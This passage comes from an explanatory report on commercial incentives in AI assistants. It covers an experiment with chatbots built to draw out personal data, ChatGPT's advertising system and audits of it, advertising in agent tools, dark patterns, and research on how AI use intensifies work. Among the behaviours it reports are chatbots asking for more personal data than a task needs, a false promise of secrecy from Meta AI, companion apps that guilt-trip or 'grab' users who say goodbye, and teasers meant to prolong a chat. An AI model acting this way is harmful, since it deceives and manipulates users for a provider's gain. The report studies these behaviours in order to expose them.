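| Reciprocal | Less than direct, more than benign | Lower | None | 4 |

People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health conditions and income less often, either because they guarded this information or because the chatbots asked about it less.

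Zhan and colleagues expected the user-benefit design to collect the most personal information, but it collected no more than the direct design. This may be because the direct chatbots were more helpful than their instructions required. In 54 percent of their conversations, they dealt with the user's request before asking for anything.

Users of the direct and user-benefit chatbots found the questions excessive, less relevant and less justified. One wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another, who wanted advice on changing jobs, expected questions about skills but was asked for name and age. Users of the reciprocal chatbots found the questions about as relevant and justified as users of the benign chatbots did, and trusted the chatbot about as much, though a few found its stories about other people inauthentic.

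Many participants protected themselves by lying. Zhan and colleagues checked the conversations of a sample of participants who admitted giving false data against the recruitment platform's records. Of the 40 cases they could confirm, 33 came from the direct and user-benefit chatbots. The benign chatbots seldom asked for personal data, so little can be inferred from their low count. The low count for the reciprocal chatbots is more informative, because they asked about as often as the direct and user-benefit ones.

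This explains why the paper's abstract calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective, although the other two collected more personal information. An advertiser has no use for a false age, so a smaller set of honest answers could be worth more. However, Zhan and colleagues did not count how many true facts each strategy obtained.

The condition for profitable steering, *S* × *c* > *D* × *L*, helps to interpret the result. Blunt questions increase disclosure (*S*), but many users notice and object (*D*). Sympathetic questions increase disclosure less and leave users' trust roughly unchanged. A provider with a reputation to protect would have more reason to choose sympathetic questions, which a well-meaning designer would also choose.

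The larger Llama model collected more data than either small model. Its users were more likely to think it asked for too much, partly because it asked several questions at once, but they didn't see a greater privacy risk. The Mistral chatbots tended to stop asking after two or three exchanges. Newer models follow instructions more reliably, so they would be better at extracting data if they complied.

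### Why the comparison with a form is weaker

Zhan and colleagues also offered 50 other people a form with fields for 14 personal details, such as age, income and religion, and one open question. People could fill it in for a more personalised chat or click a button to continue without it. Only 12 people (24 percent) gave any information. The three who completed every field all gave false details.

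By contrast, 39 of 40 people revealed something to the user-benefit chatbot that ran on the larger Llama model, and 40 of 43 did so to the reciprocal one. People also gave the chatbots more detailed answers than they gave the form. One person who asked for honeymoon advice ended up saying that the couple had met at 16 and that their mother still opposed the marriage. The longest answer to the form's open question was a remark about loving one's family and reading books.

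The gap is large, but the form was at a disadvantage. People saw it before they had received any help, and it displayed a button for declining, which the chatbots did not. Zhan and colleagues recruited the form group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and compared it with the two most successful chatbots. They also compared the share of questions that people answered in the chats (84 to 88 percent) with the share of people who completed the whole form (6 percent). By these measures, a person who gave 13 of the 14 details would count as a failure for the form but a nearly complete success for a chatbot. A fairer test would put the same questions and the same button in both a form and a chat.

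### From the laboratory to commercial assistants

Zhan and colleagues built these chatbots to extract data, so their experiment shows what is possible, not what ChatGPT, Gemini or any other commercial assistant does. The benign chatbots are closer to an ordinary assistant and rarely asked for personal data in 85 percent of their conversations. But they were small open-weight models run on a university's computers, so they can't represent a commercial product either.

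The more immediate risk may come from other businesses, since an unknown developer has little reputation to lose by offering a chatbot that collects personal data. Zhan and colleagues note that anyone can publish a custom chatbot through a service such as OpenAI's GPT Store, which had more than three million of them, and that some of these chatbots can send what users write to outside companies.

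### How a conversation selects an advertisement in ChatGPT

Providers don't need to draw out personal information that users volunteer. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* warned in November 2024 that chat logs would be valuable for targeted advertising. At the time, OpenAI had said it was not interested in putting advertisements in ChatGPT's conversations, but it began testing them in February 2026. In its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company said it chose advertisements using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with advertisements.

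A help page for users, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes how the inputs depend on a setting:

| Personalised advertisements | What can influence the choice |
|---|---|
| Off | The current conversation, general location, language |
| On | All of these, plus past chats, memory, reactions to earlier advertisements and the assistant's own personalised replies |

Suppose the runner with wide feet uses ChatGPT's free plan to ask about shoes. A system separate from the chat model compares the conversation with the available advertisements, the web pages they lead to and "context hints", which are advertisers' descriptions of conversations where their product might be relevant. If several advertisements fit, their relevance and the advertisers' bids help decide which one appears below the answer.

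OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* recommends that advertisers who set their own maximum price per click start at 3 to 5 dollars. This price gives a rough idea of what a personal detail is worth. If a runner mentions a marathon in May, and this raises the chance of a click on a suitable advertisement from 1 to 2 percent (invented figures), then at 4 dollars a click the detail earns the provider an average of 4 cents more each time it shows the advertisement. If memory is on, the provider can use the detail again in later conversations.

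In August 2026, Pogorelec reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before it personalised their advertisements, and until then would use only the current topic, rough location and type of device. This change probably applied only to Europe. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated the week before, makes the use of past chats for advertising depend on consent, according to KIberblick's German analysis, *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026). For other countries, the help page describes personalisation as a setting that users can turn off. It also states that personalised advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Past conversations may therefore already influence the advertisements shown to users in the United States, but should not yet influence those shown in Germany.

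Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw an advertisement, clicked on it and then bought something. OpenAI states that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses. An advertiser can still learn a little from a click. For example, if a shop puts a tracking tag in the link of an advertisement for people with wide feet, it can guess what a visitor who arrives through that link was discussing.

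Advertisers also send personal data to OpenAI. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes how the news site 404 Media bought two advertisements in ChatGPT to see how the targeting worked. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches with its users. A list must have more than 25,000 entries before an advertiser can target the people on it. OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours and that advertisers can't see which individuals matched, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026).

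The data company LiveRamp is reportedly extending this kind of targeting (Osmundson, 2026, *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*). OpenAI's privacy policy also allows advertisers to send OpenAI purchase data but does not specify which kinds (PPC Land, *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*).

OpenAI doesn't place advertisements near conversations about health, mental health or politics, so people don't see an advertisement for supplements under a question about cancer. However, OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether a conversation about health can influence advertisements shown later, beside a harmless topic.

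Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account. 404 Media's purchase confirmed which tools advertisers get, but advertisers can't see how the system weighs a conversation during a campaign.

OpenAI also uses data to sell its own subscriptions. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*, OpenAI switched on marketing cookies for free users and shares cookie identifiers and email addresses with advertising partners to promote its products on sites such as Instagram. WIRED found the setting on in two free accounts, but not for paying users. OpenAI's help page about this marketing gives an ad for the Pro plan as an example. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with these partners.

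### Meta's use of chats, and the defaults for training and memory

As Qiu and Mei noted, Meta may draw on chats with Meta AI to personalise content and advertisements across its apps. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking could therefore see advertisements for boots on Instagram. ChatGPT labels its advertisements and shows them below the conversation that prompted them, so the user has a chance to notice the connection. The connection may be harder to notice on Meta's apps, where an advertisement can appear days after the chat.

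Chats have uses other than advertising. King and colleagues studied 28 documents from six American providers to find out whether the companies train models on what users write. The policies date from May 2025, except for a change Anthropic announced that August.

| Provider | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Personalises across chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
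| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues conclude that all six providers appear to train on chats by default. For Amazon, they rely on a notice in the chat window because the written policies don't mention this training. They are inconsistent about Google, listing a way to opt out in the table but finding no clear one in the text. The column on storage also needs a qualification, because every provider appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, for example for safety investigations.

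Some of these details may have changed since. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports that OpenAI's default had not changed by September 2026. It also relays complaints from users who say the setting switched back on after they had turned it off. Nobody appears to have verified these complaints, and OpenAI says it respects users' choice.

Business customers usually get the opposite default. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't train on an organisation's data unless the organisation opts in. Companies can negotiate and switch providers, while an individual has to find the opt-out setting. Few people change a default, so the default probably affects far more conversations than any question an assistant might ask.

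Training gives a chatbot provider a reason to want many varied conversations. A model can learn from a well-explained problem even if the data doesn't identify the person who had it, and Microsoft says it removes names, addresses and other identifying details before training. A provider that sells advertising also has a reason to want facts about a particular person and to keep them linked to that person.

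Memory features also draw out personal information, for a purpose that users may welcome. Microsoft and OpenAI both switched memory on by default, and Microsoft's Copilot recalled "key details you share, such as your name, interests, and goals". A runner who has described their feet once doesn't have to do it again, but would have to start over with a rival assistant. Memory therefore also helps the provider keep subscribers, even on a plan with no advertisements.

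Google and OpenAI both disclose that human reviewers see some user chats, and Google asks users not to enter anything confidential. King and colleagues cite a news report in which contract workers for Meta said they routinely saw identifying details in chats. The reporters identified at least one person from the material.

### Disclosure that the answer needs

When someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, an assistant has good reason to ask about their health. The advice depends on whether they are pregnant, have had a stomach ulcer, have kidney disease or take blood thinners, so not asking would protect their privacy but might harm them. The assistant has no such reason to ask for their employer, income or full name, because the answers would not change the advice.

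That suggests a disclosure is needed if a different answer would change what the assistant should recommend, and surplus otherwise.

For the running shoes, foot width, weekly distance, old injuries and budget all pass the test, but a date of birth does not. Once the assistant knows that the runner wants to spend 100 dollars, their income adds only a hint that they could be persuaded to spend more. The models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed rich. A delivery address is unnecessary while the runner is still comparing shoes, but becomes necessary when they place an order.

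The test applies to each use of a fact as well as to the question. The assistant needs to know whether a user is pregnant to advise her on ibuprofen, but that fact is also among the most valuable to an advertiser of baby products. If the provider then stores that fact to choose advertisements, the disclosure was needed for the advice but not for the advertising. No transcript would show this problem, because the assistant had good reason to ask the question.

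*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) observes that companies tend to define the purposes of data collection in terms such as "improving services", which could justify collecting almost anything. It proposes tying collection to the task the user authorised. But people state tasks in ordinary language, so someone has to work out which facts a task requires, and a request as broad as "help me get fit" makes nearly every question defensible.

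### The missing audit of unnecessary questions

No published audit appears to have measured whether deployed assistants ask users for more personal data than a task needs. The closest studies cover software agents that look up information themselves. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) audits how agents handle information in services such as email and workplace chat, and checks, among other things, whether a task required a given fact about a person. *PrivacySkills* (2026) uses invented people in a simulated environment to test whether agents avoid opening personal records they don't need. An agent could pass both kinds of test and still ask its user for personal information it doesn't need.

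An auditor could adapt the same check to questions. Doctors or shop assistants would first list the facts relevant to each of a few hundred requests. Testers would then put the requests to an AI assistant and count the questions it asks about anything not on the list. The count alone wouldn't establish a commercial motive, since ordinary training can also produce extra questions. Testers could learn more by comparing a plan with advertisements to one without, provided that both used the same model. If extra questions were equally common on both, advertising would be an unlikely explanation, although the provider might still want the answers for memory or training.

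## Audits of advertising and engagement features in deployed assistants

Most of the tests described so far used prompts, shops or chatbots that researchers had set up themselves, whereas an audit examines the product the public uses. ChatGPT is the natural place to start, because it carries advertisements and OpenAI has promised that they don't affect its answers.

### ChatGPT's advertising programme

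OpenAI began showing ads on 9 February 2026 to logged-in American adults on its Free and low-cost Go plans. More expensive plans have no ads. Ads reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand by June, and an August update added Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. By October the programme covered 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), and OpenAI had reported advertising revenue at a rate of 1 billion dollars a year, or less than a dollar a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users.

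The standard advertisement below an answer carries a label, the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and a picture. When several advertisements fit a conversation, OpenAI chooses among them with a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Its help page gives no formula, but in the usual version the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest product wins. If a shoe shop bids 4 dollars a click and has a relevance score of 0.5, while a supplement maker bids 5 dollars and has a score of 0.3, the shop wins by 2.00 to 1.50. It pays 3 dollars a click, the lowest bid that would have matched the supplement maker's 1.50 (3 × 0.5 = 1.50).

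In February, by contrast, OpenAI wrote that it would show the most relevant advertisement first, and didn't mention bids.

ChatGPT's system for choosing ads includes its own language model. One part of the system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while the language model reads the conversation and proposes candidates. It tracks what the user wants over several turns, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

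OpenAI keeps adding ad formats to ChatGPT. One shows several products side by side (Digiday's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads*), and another, still a test, puts several advertisers in one space (MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*). In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image, so ads no longer appear only below answers. In November, OpenAI signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software lets advertisers bid for space on many websites (The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). The deals suggest that OpenAI has had more ad space than its own advertisers wanted to buy.

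*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's rules on who may advertise had also changed, four times since March. Some health and financial companies can now advertise if they meet stricter criteria, but their ads still can't appear beside conversations about personal health. OpenAI accepts no political advertising. Its help page doesn't list debt among sensitive topics, although the list may not be complete, so a person who asks how to cover the rent might see an ad from a financial company. Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended payday lenders in that same situation.

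OpenAI openly describes one commercial nudge in ChatGPT, so no audit is needed to identify it. Free users can switch advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. When they reach the limit, they can wait, or a banner may offer to let them continue if they upgrade to a paid plan or turn the advertisements back on. Either of the banner's options helps OpenAI's income.

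### How often advertisements appear

Marketing firms have counted the advertisements in ChatGPT's answers. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found them in about 13 percent of more than 400,000 answers in June. Games had the lowest rate of twelve categories, at 6.7 percent. Three months later, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported a figure for games about seven times as high.

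The difference between Robinson's and Southern's figures doesn't necessarily mean that advertising increased sevenfold, because Robinson counted answers and Southern reports chats, which can contain many answers. If each answer independently had a 6.7 percent chance of carrying an advertisement, about 46 percent of chats with nine answers would contain at least one.

The kind of question also matters. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* covers 50,006 American prompts about buying something and finds that one advertisement in seven was for the wrong topic. SE Ranking also bought its own advertisements, which ChatGPT showed more than 97,000 times in about two weeks. They brought 1,263 clicks, or about one for every 77 showings, and very few sign-ups, though these results come from a single company's campaigns.

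OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* gives a more favorable example of an online retailer whose campaigns returned three times what it spent. But OpenAI had an incentive to pick a success, and some of the retailer's customers might have bought without the ads.

### An audit with 91 simulated accounts

Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues published the first academic audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, in August 2026. It was a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers test a live product with accounts they create to imitate different users. They modelled 91 accounts on neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, and used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

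Retailers and companies in the information sector accounted for about 57 percent of the advertisements. Most of the ads promoted a company rather than a particular product, and all were clearly separated from the answers, which supports OpenAI's description of the layout. The audit found fewer than three ads per hundred conversations, far below the marketing firms' figures, perhaps because its prompts were less commercial or the programme was newer.

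Accounts modelled on poorer neighbourhoods received more advertisements, whatever their race. For every extra 1,000 dollars of median household income, the odds of receiving one were multiplied by 0.98. This sounds tiny, but it compounds. For two accounts 50,000 dollars apart, the multiplier is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

If the poorer account received an advertisement in 3 percent of conversations, the richer one would receive one in about 1.1 percent. This estimate is rough because 0.98 is a rounded number, and with rounding alone the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47.

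The audit can't show why the gap exists. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, or the simulated users' conversations may have differed in ways that attracted advertisements. Income varied only between accounts, so the effective sample size is closer to 91 than to 127,000, and a few unusual accounts could strongly affect the result. Lurie and colleagues found no significant link with race but consider their sample too small to settle that question.

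Wu and colleagues tested recommendations and found that models steered richer customers towards sponsored flights more often. This doesn't contradict the finding by Lurie and colleagues, who counted advertisements outside the answer.

Simulated users also have limits that apply to any platform. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, notes that the platform may ban the accounts, that each account has a single interest while a real person has many, and that a new account lacks the history from which a platform learns. ChatGPT can use past chats to choose advertisements, so someone who has confided in it for two years may see quite different advertisements from those shown to a new test account.

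### Why answer independence is hard to test

In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) say they know of no other audit of advertising in a deployed chatbot. So there is no published test of OpenAI's promise of "answer independence", meaning that advertising doesn't change ChatGPT's answers.

Lurie and colleagues could count advertisements because OpenAI labels them, but no label shows when advertising has changed an answer. If ChatGPT recommends a shoe brand that also advertises there, the payment may not be the reason. Big brands buy more advertising and also appear more often in the text from which models learn. When personalisation is on, OpenAI may also use ChatGPT's reply to choose an advertisement, so a reply that praises a brand can cause that brand's advertisement to appear.

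According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can't see the advertisements unless the user shares one with it. If so, the model can't adapt an answer to the advertisement below it. But training on a measure tied to advertising revenue could still bias its answers. There is no evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT this way. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check because they have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning.

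### Two comparisons that could test it

The ad-free version of the Free plan makes it fairly easy to test whether advertisements affect which brands the assistant mentions. Testers could open pairs of new accounts in the same place, switch advertisements off in one account of each pair, and ask both the same shopping questions at the same moment. They would then compare how often each brand appears in the answers. A third account, identical to the one with advertisements on, would show how much answers vary by chance. Researchers have used this method to measure how much Google personalises its search results.

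To detect a rise from 50 to 55 percent in how often ChatGPT recommends a brand, testers would need about 1,600 answers from each version, by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a rise from 50 to 52 percent would take nearly 10,000 from each. Lurie and colleagues collected far more than that, so a test of this size is feasible. The testers should also turn off any tools that only one version has, because those tools could explain a difference.

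If OpenAI had tuned one model for everybody, however, both accounts would give the same biased answers and the test would show no difference. In a second design, which could detect some of this bias, twenty or thirty companies would agree to advertise on ChatGPT only in randomly chosen weeks. Testers would ask for recommendations throughout, using accounts with advertisements switched off, and compare the paid weeks with the unpaid ones. Because the weeks are chosen at random, a brand's fame can't explain the difference. This comes close to the comparison in Qiu and Mei's definition, with and without the commercial intervention.

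The coin-toss design would run for only a few weeks, too short to reveal an effect that arrives with the next round of training. It could also miss favouritism that the provider reserves for its largest customers. A null result would therefore rule out little more than quick, direct favouritism towards the companies in the trial. Separately, advertising could win a company more reviews and web traffic, which ChatGPT's search might then pick up without any favouritism. Neither design would detect a model that had started to encourage shopping more in general.

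### Advertisements that the model reads first

ChatGPT shows advertisements directly to the user. With an agent, an advertisement can instead appear in the material the agent uses to write its answer. For example, an agent looking for running shoes might call a shopping tool that returns ten pairs, one of which is a paid placement. The user reads only the answer the model writes from those results.

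Many agents call such tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside programs, called servers, that provide the tools. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 responded without requiring a login. They sent harmless test queries to the tools that only read information, and used language models to help identify results that contained advertising. They also examined the code of 122,656 packages that people install on their own computers.

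Advertising was rare. Signs of it appeared on 579 of the open servers (0.57 percent) and in 52 of the packages (0.04 percent). Only 226 servers returned advertisements in response to the queries.

The advertisements that did appear were poorly disclosed. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 of them for five things: a sponsored label, the advertiser's name, the reason for the selection, the commercial relationship, and separation from unpaid results. Only 9.3 percent had an explicit label, and 42.2 percent had none of the five. About 65 percent of the links hid their destination, so an agent would have to open them to learn what it was recommending.

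The advertisements varied with the query. Repeating a query returned nearly the same ones, with an overlap of 0.94 (1 means identical). Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42. Keeping the topic but changing the purpose, mostly by asking where to buy the item, lowered it by 0.40. Each tool's disclosure stayed the same throughout.

The money usually goes to someone other than the assistant's provider. The server's operator inserted the advertisements on about half of the 226 servers, although it was unclear who had inserted 41.7 percent of the advertisements. Most were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if the user buys. The operator may have added such a link to a product that the tool would have returned anyway, so the link alone doesn't prove steering. Paid placements, which can change the selection or order of results, were much rarer, with 197 on 9 servers compared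 with 2,954 affiliate links on 97 servers.

Operators also have a reason to omit the label. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, though in Liu's tests the label had little effect. Even when the operator includes the label, the model processes it as ordinary text and can omit it from the answer, as the models tested by Wu and colleagues often did. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a separate field for each paid item, which the user's software would display whatever the model writes.

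The low percentages are shares of servers and don't measure how much each server is used. One popular shopping server could reach more people than a thousand obscure ones. The census also couldn't examine 159,724 servers because they required a login. It checked the tools' responses but not the assistants' answers, so nobody yet knows how often these advertisements appear in an answer.

### A catalogue of dark patterns

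*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, May 2026), a report for the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes 37 dark patterns that chatbots could use. Joshi et al. collected patterns from earlier research on websites, games and social media, kept the ones that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. The report covers both general assistants and companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character.

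| Group of patterns | Example from a general assistant | Example from a companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | Meta AI promised to keep a user's secret | None described |
| Misleading design | ChatGPT's break reminder gives "keep chatting" the prominent button | Replika advertises a companion that "truly cares" |
| Prolonged engagement | ChatGPT ended an answer with a teaser about what it could reveal next | Replika rewards users for logging in every day |
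| False emotional connection | Chatbots agree with users at the expense of accuracy | Cute AI pleaded with a user not to leave |
| Pressure to spend | ChatGPT counts down the messages left on its better model and suggests an upgrade | Replika sent blurred "romantic selfies" that the user couldn't view |

The examples show that these patterns have occurred at least once, but not how often, although Joshi and colleagues write of the "prevalence" of some. They say that a pattern can arise from a model's training without anyone intending it. They found no cases of two of the most worrying patterns: aiming advertisements at people in moments of vulnerability, and making users pay to avoid losing something such as their stored memories.

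Some of the examples are stronger than others. In response to a question about furniture for a certain style of room, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, the existing furniture and the budget. Joshi and colleagues classify these questions as part of a pattern of extracting personal data, but accept that such questions can help. Different dimensions would change the advice, so by the test in the previous section the assistant needed to ask. Meta AI's promise, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", is harder to defend because the company may use the conversation and contractors may read it. The tone was playful, but the promise was false and encouraged disclosure.

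ChatGPT's break reminder suggests that users take a break, which a provider that cared only about time spent would not do. But the reminder displays the option to continue more prominently, as a large black button, while the way out is plain text that reads "This was helpful".

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The best measurements of an engagement tactic come from companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye, which signals that the app is about to lose the user's attention. Users said goodbye in 11 to 23 percent of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and the share exceeded half in some of the longest conversations.

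Researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people judged whether each reply to the farewell was manipulative. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertisements | Sold premium features |
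|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Summaries usually cite the average for the first five apps, which is 37.4 percent. Including Flourish lowers it to 31 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the user was neglecting the character, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

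De Freitas and colleagues take the result for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, as evidence that a company's aims shape its app's behaviour. The comparison is consistent with a commercial explanation but can't establish one, since Flourish also differs from the other apps in purpose and style. Advertising alone doesn't predict the pattern either. Among the five commercial apps, those with advertising included the two with the highest rates and the one with the lowest. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and on Character.ai users create the characters. A character may be possessive and clingy because someone wrote it that way and other people enjoyed it.

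### Whether the tactics keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then sent a prepared goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and the person could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
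|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the friendly one did. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times more engagement applies only to the number of messages. Time spent chatting rose at most about sixfold, an increase of 82 seconds.

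Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even after the chatbot described grabbing their arm. Ordinary conversational habits may also explain part of the difference, because "take care" closes an exchange, while "one more thing" means a person has to write again to hear the rest.

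The "one more thing" reply held people longest and annoyed them least. Among people who kept chatting, 4 percent reacted negatively to it, compared with 33 percent for the grabbed-arm reply. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. In the condition for profitable steering, *D* is large for clumsy tactics and small for a mild hook. A company that tested replies for profit would probably drop the grabbed-arm reply and keep the "one more thing" reply.

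### What may carry over to general assistants

De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps because they differ from assistants such as ChatGPT, so the 37 percent figure is not an estimate for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A person who asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula usually closes the window without saying goodbye, and a plea to stay would seem absurd. The emotional examples from Replika and Cute AI in the report by Joshi and colleagues also come from companion apps.

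The curiosity hook needs no emotional bond, so it could carry over more easily to general-purpose assistants. Joshi and colleagues found a teaser in ChatGPT that works much like "one more thing", mentioning something interesting but holding it back until the user replies. They also note that ChatGPT and Claude frequently end answers with questions or offers of further help. But their evidence for the teaser is a single screenshot, which can't establish how common teasers are, and the experiment measured the effect of a hook after a user said goodbye, not at the end of an ordinary answer.

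Testers could count teasers in ChatGPT using the same paired accounts that would test answer independence, one with advertisements and one without. OpenAI says that it does not "optimize for time spent". Clearly more teasers in the accounts with advertisements would be hard to reconcile with that statement. Equal numbers would be less conclusive, since training could have rewarded long conversations on every plan.

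## Workplace studies of whether assistants make people work more

At work, accepting an assistant's offer of further help can mean taking on another task. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to summarise the month's sales figures. The assistant ends its answer by offering to turn the summary into slides, and she accepts. Because the assistant makes it so easy to start things, she also attempts a forecast, which she would never have tried alone. Her manager notices how fast the summary arrived and asks for one every week.

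She does the forecast because the tool makes it easy, the weekly summaries because her employer demands more, and the slides because the assistant proposed them. All three add to her work. This is called work intensification, which means more work per hour, more kinds of task, or work that spreads into breaks and evenings. Only the slides could count as a nudge by the assistant. But under metered pricing the provider earns money from all the extra work, so you can't tell from a growing AI bill what caused it.

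### Eight months inside one company

The best-known evidence comes from *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), a study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. From April to December 2025, the two University of California, Berkeley researchers observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews.

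Employees took on work that other people used to do. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. This made more work for the engineers, who had to coach colleagues and finish their half-working code.

Work also spread into breaks. People sent prompts at lunch, during meetings or just before leaving their desks, so that the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to an assistant felt more like chatting than starting work. Many also kept several tasks going at once, for example by writing code themselves while an agent produced another version.

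Most of this fits the first cause, the ease of starting. But expectations also rose without any order from management, as people saw their colleagues working faster and that pace became normal. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that extra effort gradually became standard performance. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

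Ranganathan and Ye don't describe the assistant proposing any of the extra tasks. That doesn't rule out such proposals, since an employee who accepts the assistant's offer to make slides may later remember the slides as their own idea.

Fieldwork like this can show how extra work comes about, but not how much of it AI caused. The researchers had no similar company without AI for comparison, and a technology company of this size may get busier in any year. They also don't report how many hours people worked before and after. Staff at a technology company may be unusually keen to experiment. Ranganathan and Ye write that AI tools "consistently" intensified work, but a study of one company can't establish that. They describe the research as still in progress.

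### Records of hours and activity

A larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, within a year. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for general trends, such as a busy year.

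Output per developer doubled, but working time grew much less. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1 before the goal was set. The share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent, and the time between a developer's first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes after adoption.

Even these modest increases are probably overestimates. He and colleagues measured working time from the timestamps of code changes and reviews, and a developer who produces more leaves more timestamps. Someone who always worked until six but used to submit nothing after five would appear to work an hour longer once they began submitting code at six. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. Most of it came from higher daily output, as pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. The number of pull requests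 per reviewer also doubled, which matches what the Berkeley researchers saw among engineers.

The announcement had little immediate effect. Output rose when each developer started using AI and was higher among those who used it more, so the tool seems to have mattered more than the order. But every developer had the same target, so the study can't show whether they would have used the saved time to produce more code without one.

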